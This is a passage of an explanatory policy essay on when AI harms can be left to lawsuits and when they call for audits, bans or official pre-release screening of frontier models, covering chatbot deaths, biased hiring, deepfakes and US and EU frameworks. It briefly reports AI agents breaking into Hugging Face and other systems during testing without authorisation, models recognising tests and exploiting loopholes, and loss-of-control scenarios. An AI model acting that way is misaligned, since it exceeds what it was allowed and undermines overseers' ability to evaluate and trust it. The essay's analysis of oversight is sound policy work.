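The biggest changes came without a judge's order. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, which suggests the lawsuit at least hastened them. Character.AI's decision is harder to attribute, because Garcia's case was a year old by then and US senators had just proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. With Hugging Face, OpenAI announced stricter isolation and monitoring in August, a month before anyone sued. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, as Shavell's model would predict, but embarrassment and fear of new laws may have contributed too.

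### What the record cannot show

Lawsuits reveal only the harms that someone contested, so a regulator can't conclude from this list that AI mostly harms authors and teenagers. Suppose chatbots contribute to 50 deaths and biased hiring software denies 50,000 applicants a job. If 40 of the families sue and none of the applicants do, court records will contain 40 cases about chatbots and none about hiring.

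The number of cases also depends on the lawyers and funding available. Tech Justice Law and its partners brought 16 of the cases against OpenAI, and copyright owners have well-funded trade associations. If another group of lawyers began to specialise in wrongly denied insurance claims, there would be more of those cases even if insurers' software had not got worse.

Lawsuits also cannot show how often chatbots make a suicidal person's situation worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever software they used, and a chatbot may have persuaded others to get help. As with Vioxx, finding out requires comparing groups, and no claimant has the data to do that.

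Court results are just as hard to generalise from. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) argues that the two sides usually settle when they agree about who would win, so the cases that reach judgment tend to be close ones. Under its simplest assumptions, claimants win about half of the cases that reach judgment, however strong or weak the settled cases were. If juries found a defect in half of the chatbot cases they heard, regulators could therefore infer little about the share of chatbots that are defective.

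Settlements remove further evidence. Garcia's settlement terms are confidential, and no jury decided whether Character.AI contributed to her son's death.

### Should authorities leave these harms to the victims?

The best argument for leaving these harms to the injured parties is that they knew things no examiner could have known. No official would have asked a chatbot about Mark Walters or tested whether it could recite a particular article in the *Times*. Lawsuits also open company records. Bartz's lawyers used their suit to learn how Anthropic had obtained its books.

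Once injured parties sue, courts can fit the remedy to the facts. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. A regulator screening the model before release would have had to take a position on fair use for every developer at once, with less evidence, and might have blocked useful products.

The main argument against relying on injured parties is delay. Mobley will have waited four years to learn whether others can sue alongside him, and a hiring system may go through several versions in that time. Injured parties also have unequal means. The *Times* can spend millions of dollars a year on a case, whereas most people depend on a lawyer who will work for a share of the award. Companies try to move users' claims from court to private arbitration. Bot Mutiny notes that a judge refused xAI's request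 to do this in a dispute over subscriptions, but only because the notice on xAI's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

Delay matters less when money can make up for it. An author who receives $3,000 two years late has lost little by waiting, and a publisher that wins against OpenAI can still collect. I would leave copyright claims to the copyright owners. I would also leave false statements to the people they concern, as long as companies offer a quick way to get errors corrected. Intrusions into company systems can be left mainly to the affected companies if somebody tells them, but not when an agent might reach a hospital or a power station.

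Deaths are different because even the earliest lawsuit comes too late for the first victim. Character.AI's restriction on minors took effect 21 months after Sewell's death. Parents should still be able to sue, because liability gives companies a reason to protect other children and the parents have valuable evidence. But a regulator could also require a few basic protections before release, such as age checks and a tested response to signs of suicidal intent. A uniform standard would suit chatbots that children use, since they need much the same protections whichever company makes them.

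## AI harms that no injured party can be relied on to contest

How a legislature should respond to a harm that nobody contests depends on which of the seven questions the harm fails. If employers had to tell job applicants that software had scored them, some applicants could challenge a biased ranking. A notice would not help the victims of an attack on the power grid, who already know they have lost power. Failing any one of six of the questions can leave a harm with nobody to challenge it. The remaining question, staying power, matters only once somebody has sued.

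### Too large or too late

Some harms would cost more than any developer could pay and happen too suddenly for anyone to sue in time. They include attacks that kill large numbers of people, attacks on infrastructure, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

The evidence that AI can contribute to such harms is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in real operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would give a novice meaningful help in developing such weapons, so the companies added safeguards before release. They had strong commercial reasons to show that the models were safe and could not do so,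 though this doesn't prove that the models were dangerous. The evidence on loss of control includes an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, where they did modest damage.

In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the dilution factor was high mainly because the developer could pay only a tenth of the damages, and making it easier to sue would not change that. Punitive damages for near misses might help, since a company that has narrowly avoided a catastrophe can still pay. But money cannot compensate people who have died, so preventing these harms matters far more than collecting damages afterward.

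### Unnoticed

Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants from one ethnic group and 540 of 1,000 applicants with similar finances from another. At the first group's approval rate, the second group would have received 60 more loans, but none of its 460 rejected applicants can tell whether they would have received one of them.

Someone with all 2,000 files could see the problem, because a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such comparisons. With only 100 applicants from each group, it would arise by chance about four times in ten. So even a group of suspicious borrowers would struggle to prove bias from their own rejection letters, as the claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* have found with job applications.

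An inspector also has to know which applicants belong to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity or health. The European Union's AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission to companies that deploy those systems and to developers and deployers of other AI. One of its examples is software that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

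The amendment also accounts for bias that a deployer may introduce. An employer might set a cut-off score that excludes most older applicants, even though the developer's tests found nothing wrong. An authority that checked the software only before sale would miss this. The authority would do better to require audits of real decisions, repeated whenever the employer changes the settings.

### Too small for each victim

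The shopping agent that overcharges each user by $2 is the simplest example of a harm too small for any one victim to contest. In other cases, the victims have never used the AI product. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes a programmer who uses an AI tool to write software. The tool produces code with a security flaw, and people who later use the software are harmed. They may not know that the tool exists. If they find out, its developer can blame the programmer for not checking the code.

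Programmers will not necessarily demand a safer tool either. Kolt points out that many cannot judge how secure a tool's code is, so they won't pay more for one that writes more secure code. The tool's developer therefore has little reason to spend money on security, much as a factory has little reason to reduce its carbon emissions when other people suffer the effects.

Losses of this kind can add up. Kolt cites a 2017 breach in which one flaw in widely used software exposed the financial records of 143 million people. The credit bureau Equifax, which lost the records, agreed two years later to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with federal and state authorities. That is about $4 per person, too little to pay for an hour of a lawyer's time, but the total is a large sum for an agency to collect at once.

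Wrong information also does diffuse harm. If an AI search tool gives a million people a wrong answer that wastes five minutes each, it wastes more than 40 years of full-time work in total, but nobody will sue over five minutes. Sometimes a company has enough at stake to act for its users. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers soon after the chatbot's release in 2022 because too many were wrong and its moderators could not check them all. It could do this without going to court because it controlled what appeared on its own site, but nobody has that control over the web as a whole.

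### Nobody holds the claim

A harm can be large and visible without falling on anyone in particular. Suppose five million people vote in an election that one candidate would have won by 10,000 votes. A chatbot could reverse the result by persuading 5,001 of that candidate's supporters, about one voter in 1,000, to switch to the opponent. Many countries let a defeated candidate contest an election, but the candidate would have to show that 5,001 people switched because of the chatbot, and voters may change their minds for any reason. Everyone else has only a general interest in a fair election, which American courts do not accept as an injury.

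Software can affect politics without anyone intending it. Kolt discusses the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies usually design to maximize clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by making users more predictable, and people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. If such an algorithm makes a country's politics angrier, the country's citizens share the damage whether or not they use the site.

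Laws that define harm only as harm to individuals do not cover these cases. Canada's draft AI law, for example, covered physical or psychological harm, property damage, and economic loss suffered by an individual. A court applying that definition could compensate someone defrauded with a fake video, but could not address a general decline in trust in genuine videos.

Future people are in an even weaker position. Someone born in 2060 cannot object to a model released in 2026, and by the time they can sue, the developer may no longer exist. Parents and governments may object for them, but they also have their own interests to weigh, including the benefits they expect from AI in their lifetimes.

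### A known victim and an unreachable wrongdoer

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images, often showing a real person naked, made without that person's consent. The victim usually has a strong motive to act and a clear injury, but may not be able to find anyone to sue.

A 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind a "nudification" app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes. She says a classmate used it on a beach photo from her Instagram account. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the two people she named as its developers apparently live in Belarus, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. The news site Indicator expected their location to be the biggest obstacle to the lawsuit, because they are hard to serve with court papers there.

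Claimants tend to look for a defendant they can reach. In Pennsylvania, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school after male pupils allegedly made sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that they also sued several AI companies but could not name them. Victims have a better chance when a well-known company made the tool. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, describes a growing case against Stability AI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The claimants say others used the companies' tools to create sexual images of them as children.

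The people who make and host such images also target politicians. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. They found live fake images of eight members, all women. The connection was often indirect, with 22 members appearing on pages that placed a link to a nudification app beside their photo or biography. These politicians are prominent and have staff and lawyers, but Shultz and colleagues found that under the existing rules, they still had to find the material and report it themselves. The right to have search results removed applies to one person and one web address at a time.

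#### Banning the tool

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a developer if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without much technical skill and the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The second condition covers general image generators, so their developers must now have working safeguards. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

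The ban lets an authority act before anyone has made an image of a particular victim, and without finding out who uploaded the photo. Council of the EU (2026) papers show that Belgium supported it as a way "to ensure adequate ex-ante protection". But the ban does not require officials to screen and approve image generators before release. National authorities and the EU's AI Office look for violations afterwards. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that people and organisations can also complain to these authorities or enforce the ban in court themselves.

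*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. Together the ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The only site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). One day is far too short to judge the ban, but being under an EU country's jurisdiction probably helps explain why that site appeared to be down.

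Even proving a violation can be difficult. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist, to avoid abusing a real one. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. But the law protects real people, so an operator could reply that its safeguards would have stopped a real photo. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how sites process pictures, or making it legal for testers to use real photos that volunteers have donated for testing.

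The fines may do little to deter small operators. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that large companies face whichever figure is higher, while small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, and an authority might not be able to collect it.

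Requiring approval before release would not solve this problem, because an anonymous operator who ignores a ban would also ignore a licensing rule. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 22 nudification sites, had to sue some of them without naming them because they had concealed their ownership. Authorities can more easily reach the companies that these sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on services from Google and Cloudflare, and the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve.

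### When public action should mean screening

If nobody will contest a harm, there is a case for public action. An authority can ban a practice, inspect records, sue on behalf of many victims, or publish information. Screening a product before release makes sense only if the harm is also severe or irreversible, some sign of it is detectable before release, and the authority can detect that sign.

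The last two conditions are distinct. A model's ability to help design a dangerous virus exists once training ends, so in principle someone can detect it before release. But an authority that lacks biologists or full access to the model could not detect it.

A rough calculation shows how the conditions fit together. Let r be the share of products that are dangerous, d the chance that a check detects a dangerous one, and H the harm that action after release would come too late to prevent. Let c be the cost of the check, f the chance that it wrongly stops a safe product, and L the loss when that happens. Screening is worth its cost if

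r × d × H > c + (1 − r) × f × L

Suppose one frontier model in 100 is dangerous, and each dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm that nobody could prevent after release. A check before release that finds 60% of the dangerous models would prevent an average of $60 million of harm per model checked. Suppose the check costs $20 million per model and wrongly delays one safe model in 20, at a loss of $500 million per delay. The total cost is then about $45 million per model, so the check is worthwhile. If it found only 40% of the dangerous models, it would prevent an average of $40 million of harm per model and would not be worthwhile.

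Suppose a biased hiring product would do $6 million of harm, spread evenly over two years. An audit after two months could prevent all but the first $500,000. If three products in ten are biased, a perfect check before release would prevent, on average, only $150,000 more harm per product than the audit. Being able to stop the bias may not make it any less unfair, but an authority that can act within two months has much less reason to delay every product.

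| Harm | Would action after release come too late? | Could a test find it before release? | Could an authority run the test? | Most suitable public action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a mass-casualty attack | Yes | Often, since the ability is in the model | Yes, with specialists and full access | Screening before release |
| Loss of control | Possibly, and it could happen before release | Partly | Only with access during development | Checks that start before the developer uses the system internally |
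| Bias in hiring or lending | Usually not | Only in part, since deployers can introduce it | Yes, with the deployer's records | Audits of real decisions |
| Small overcharges | No | Not if sellers agree commissions later | Yes, with records of purchases | An enforcement agency that can order refunds |
| Falling public trust | Perhaps | No | No accepted test exists | Research, and rules against specific deceptive practices |
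| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, once someone shares an image | Yes, and a purpose-built site advertises it | Yes, if testers may use real photos | A ban, and duties for app stores, hosts and payment companies |

Damage to public trust is the hardest of these harms for an authority to test for. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated text can influence people as effectively as human-written text. A regulator could repeat such an experiment with a new model before release, but would not learn from it what happens when both sides in an election use similar models, or when voters learn to distrust everything they read. Those effects depend on how millions of people respond to each other, which nobody can observe in advance.

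Letting a government block models for damaging public trust is also dangerous, because officials might be tempted to count criticism of the government as damage. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons leaves them much less room for that kind of abuse.

### Kolt's argument for planning ahead

Kolt calls rare, large-scale harms from AI "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He argues that companies will not prevent them voluntarily, because competition rewards whoever releases the most capable system first, and a company bears only a fraction of the losses if that system causes a disaster.

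Governments should therefore try to anticipate such harms instead of waiting for them. Kolt gives three reasons: early action can be much cheaper than repair, it keeps other policy options open, and compensation cannot undo some harms. As an example of the last, he imagines attackers exploiting a weakness in AI systems that control aviation infrastructure, killing thousands of people and setting off a war.

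When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, Kolt would give extra weight to the worst outcome. He draws on the maximin principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes as choosing "the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Suppose that releasing a model without a check would bring $100 billion in benefits if all went well and $1 trillion in losses if it did not. A check would delay some of the benefits and prevent most of the losses, changing the figures to $80 billion and $200 billion. A regulator following maximin would require the check whatever the odds. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would favour the check only if the chance of disaster were above about 2.4%.

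Maximin is a poor guide when a regulator has good evidence that the chance is far below that level, and Sunstein himself considers it unsuitable for most policies. Kolt also rejects putting safety above everything else, because restrictions can hold back useful products and even research that would make AI safer.

He also recommends combining screening with other safeguards, chosen so that they would not all fail for the same reason. If two independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous models, together they miss only 1%. But if both rely on the developer's test results, a single mistake in those results could make both fail. An authority that screens models should therefore run some tests of its own, and other safeguards should still work if those tests fail.

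### The case for relying on liability

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that legislators cannot foresee the uses of a general technology, because users and companies will invent many of them after the law has passed. Legislators should therefore, they conclude, make companies liable for harmful results instead of prescribing in advance how to build AI. They add that companies tend to find ways around detailed advance rules.

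Kretschmer and colleagues' main example was the draft AI Act, which required developers to train high-risk systems on data that were complete and "free of errors". A developer can be sure that data contain no errors only if it already knows the truth, and even perfect data become outdated. The draft also relied on people to oversee AI systems. They replied that people react too slowly to stop some harms and are unlikely to find rare ones by checking a sample of results.

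Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability according to who can prevent the problem. If a car park uses software to read number plates, the developer should update it when the country changes the design of its plates, and the car park should guard against drivers with fake ones. A chatbot changes constantly and learns from its users, so its developer and deployer should share responsibility when users feed it misleading data. For systems like this, they would replace the high-risk rules with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly. The developer could not pass this duty on to its customers by contract.

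That duty would work well for the accountant. No legislator had to predict that a chatbot would accuse him of fraud, and the companies can correct the error once he complains. The duty would work for a biased ranking only if somebody found the bias, so it would need audits as well.

### Applying both arguments to large and late harms

A duty to correct unlawful results cannot help people killed in a mass-casualty attack, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make developers careful enough beforehand. Kretschmer and colleagues' proposal therefore fails for these harms, and Kolt's three reasons for acting early all apply.

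Their point about foresight still matters, because an examiner will not know how to test for a disaster that is impossible to predict. For such disasters, Kolt's argument supports research, incident reports and emergency preparation more than screening. But some of the largest dangers can now be predicted. An authority can test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon without predicting every use of the model. It should not present a pass on that test as proof that the model is safe in general.

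Companies' efforts to get around the rules are a more serious problem for screening than when Kretschmer and colleagues wrote. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models themselves now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An examiner might therefore see safer behaviour than users will. In the calculation above, this would lower d, the chance of detecting a dangerous model, and could make a check cost more than it saves. A regulator should improve the tests and keep monitoring the model after release, since lawsuits cannot make up for what the tests miss.

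The two sides are closer on catastrophes than their general positions suggest. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may ban some AI systems in advance, including applications with risks like those of nuclear technology. But a model that could help someone kill thousands of people is not as easy to recognise as a nuclear reactor, and may look just like a model that could not. Somebody would have to examine the model before its release to apply their exception.

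## Setting up official screening for advanced AI

A legislature that wants officials to examine powerful AI models before release has to decide what triggers a review, which harms the examiners look for, who does the testing, how long it may take, what result stops a release, what the public learns and who can appeal. A poor choice on one of these can undermine good choices on the others. For example, even an excellent test is no use if the developer may decline to take it.

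The US federal government began to make these choices in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony over doubts about a similar policy. The order instructs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the largest models and separate rules for risky uses, such as hiring.

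### What triggers a review

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than a tenth of that computing poses "systemic risk", a large-scale risk to society. Developers can estimate the amount of computing before training ends, and officials can check it. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce equally capable models with less computing.

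Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), selects models by capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Capability is a closer measure of danger, but officials can test only the models that developers choose to show them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

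The two triggers would probably work better together. Every model above a computing threshold could take a short test, and only those that did well at dangerous tasks would need a full review.

A review triggered by a model's release comes too late to screen the developer's earlier internal use of it. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state how they have assessed catastrophic risks from internal use, but no official has to examine the model at that stage.

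### Which harms to test for

The federal test covers only cyber capabilities. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued in June that testing should be mandatory and should also cover biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

California's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than the federal test, but each developer decides how to assess that risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not require red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

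Hacking is a natural place to start because it is fairly easy to measure. An examiner can give a model 100 programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model will escape its operators' control. An authority that starts with hacking may therefore keep testing only for risks that are easy to measure and neglect this one.

One sign of this failure is a series of incidents that the tests were not designed to predict. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) states that, by late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. A test of hacking skill measures whether a model can break into a system when told to, but not whether it will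 do so unasked.

### Who does the testing

Developers know their own models best, so most regimes start with them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 follows. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the companies' plans must be and how to sort the incident reports it receives.

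SB 53 is weaker on checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. These are all fire alarms, and few people outside a frontier developer are close enough to its work to raise one.

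A law that Illinois's governor signed on July 6, 2026 requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this, and describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as an apparently coordinated set. California's law requires openness, and New York's combines incident reports with an oversight office.

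A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators, assign them to companies, and bar them from having financial ties to the developers they assess. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questions whether a new industry of private assessors is needed at all. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than private assessors.

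Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems. A company that makes hiring software, for example, will check it against the Act's requirements and declare that it complies. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The delay may matter less to job applicants than it seems, because a developer's self-assessment would miss any bias that an employer introduced later.

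The Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate these models itself.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes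 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things that a visiting examiner would miss, such as a worrying result that nobody wrote up. But unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to be there, these evaluators depend on the company's permission. A regulator that relies on their reports should worry if the company narrows the agreed scope, if redactions increase, or if an evaluator loses access after publishing criticism.

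Examiners can also be too close to the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. But the ones the paper names already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may find it harder to challenge the NSA than a company.

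### How long a review may take

Under the federal framework, officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure that want to strengthen their defences. The Congressional Research Service notes that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

Official screening depends heavily on how many specialists the authority employs. Suppose developers release 40 models a year and a thorough review takes ten specialists one month. The authority would need about 33 specialists if the models arrived at even intervals, but 80 if eight arrived in the same month.

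Regulators also need a rule for what happens when the examiners run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. The 60-day rule in the American drug law of 1938 had a similar weakness.

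If developers had to wait until examiners finished, an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. A reasonable compromise would be to set a deadline that examiners can extend once if they name the danger they are still investigating. An agency with too few experts will probably ask for many extensions, or clear models based on the developers' own results.

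### What result stops a release

None of the American frameworks specifies a test result that would block a release. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would restrict all applications of frontier AI, according to Lawfare. SB 53 passed the following year without the audits or the shutdown requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch".

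The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The state later overhauled the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups it with California's transparency law.

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the EU doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing one.

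#### Voluntary review or licensing?

The claim that the federal framework is voluntary has been in dispute since its first weeks. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

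The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The order's text supports the opposite view, since it expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, call the American approach comparatively light-touch. They note that developers face no penalty under the order for staying out, but expect that those who do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

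This is not formally approval regulation, because a developer breaks no law merely by releasing a model that the NSA has never examined. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a rival's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to do as it was asked. OpenAI waited for the government's agreement, which is the main burden of licensing, without the published standard and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. This is the experience of only two companies in one summer, so it does not establish a settled system.

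The GPT-5.6 episode also shows that an authority has options besides approving or refusing a model. It could let the developer release the model to vetted users while examiners investigate a doubtful result, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm.

### An illustration with 40 models

How strict an authority should be depends on how often its test makes each of the two errors of screening, clearing a dangerous product and holding up a safe one. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, of which 2 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would give these results each year:

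| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Safe models | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| All models | 5.6 | 34.4 | 40 |

About two in three flagged models are safe, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A flag is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but poor proof that it is dangerous.

If each test costs $20 million and delaying a safe model costs $500 million, as in the earlier calculation, testing 40 models a year costs $800 million and the delays cost $1.9 billion, for a total of $2.7 billion. Screening stops 1.8 dangerous models a year, so it is worthwhile if each of them would otherwise do at least $1.5 billion of harm that later action could not prevent.

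That figure is an average over dangerous models, most of which might never cause a disaster. If only one dangerous model in 100 would cause a disaster, that disaster would have to cost at least $150 billion.

The threshold changes a good deal with the design of the review.

| Design | Harm per dangerous model above which screening is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The test described above | $1.5 billion |
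| Every model also has to wait, at a cost of $45 million each | $2.5 billion |
| The test catches only 45% of dangerous models | $3 billion |
| Flagged models take an equally accurate second test, and the authority holds up only those that fail both | $0.7 billion |

The 45% case could easily arise. If one of the two dangerous models can help with a cyberattack and the other with a biological weapon, a test that covers only cyberattacks will miss the second model however good the examiners are.

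Retesting models that fail the first test would cut the number of safe models held up from 3.8 to about 0.4, if the second test is quick and its errors are independent of the first test's. But it would also let through an average of 0.38 dangerous models a year instead of 0.2. If each dangerous model would do more than about $9 billion of harm, the authority should hold up every model that fails the first test, despite the extra delays.

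### What the public learns

The White House met its August 1 deadline for completing the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

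According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large developers had read the White House's AI review framework by September, but open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, had largely been left out. A small developer that can't read the criteria can't prepare to meet them. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that a government that reviews AI models needs public oversight itself.

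An authority has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers would learn what officials worry about most. But these reasons don't justify hiding which models need a review, how long a review takes or what happens to a model that fails.

The same distinction applies to trusted partners, who get the strongest models before anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists wants the federal standards institute, NIST, to publish the criteria for choosing them. If a regulator does not publish its criteria, its critics cannot tell whether it treats similar applicants alike, and neither can its auditors unless they have special access.

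### Who can appeal

Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court, and the export control statute exempts decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review. A developer whose model the government holds up may therefore have few legal options. In Europe, a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. After six months, it can also ask the Commission to reconsider a decision that its model poses systemic risk.

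Without appeals or published criteria, officials could use a review for political ends. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The administration could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's political content. The think tank, a persistent critic of Trump, offers these as possibilities and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Because the criteria are secret, the public cannot tell whether the export controls were a sensible precaution, a punishment or both.

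Warning signs would include different treatment of similar models, refusals without reasons and conditions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Judges could examine classified evidence in private, as they do in other national security cases.

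If only developers can appeal, however, officials will face pressure from only one side. A company that loses sales because its model was wrongly refused will sue, but the people endangered by a wrongly cleared model do not yet know they are in danger. An authority that wants to avoid lawsuits would then have a reason to clear doubtful models.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

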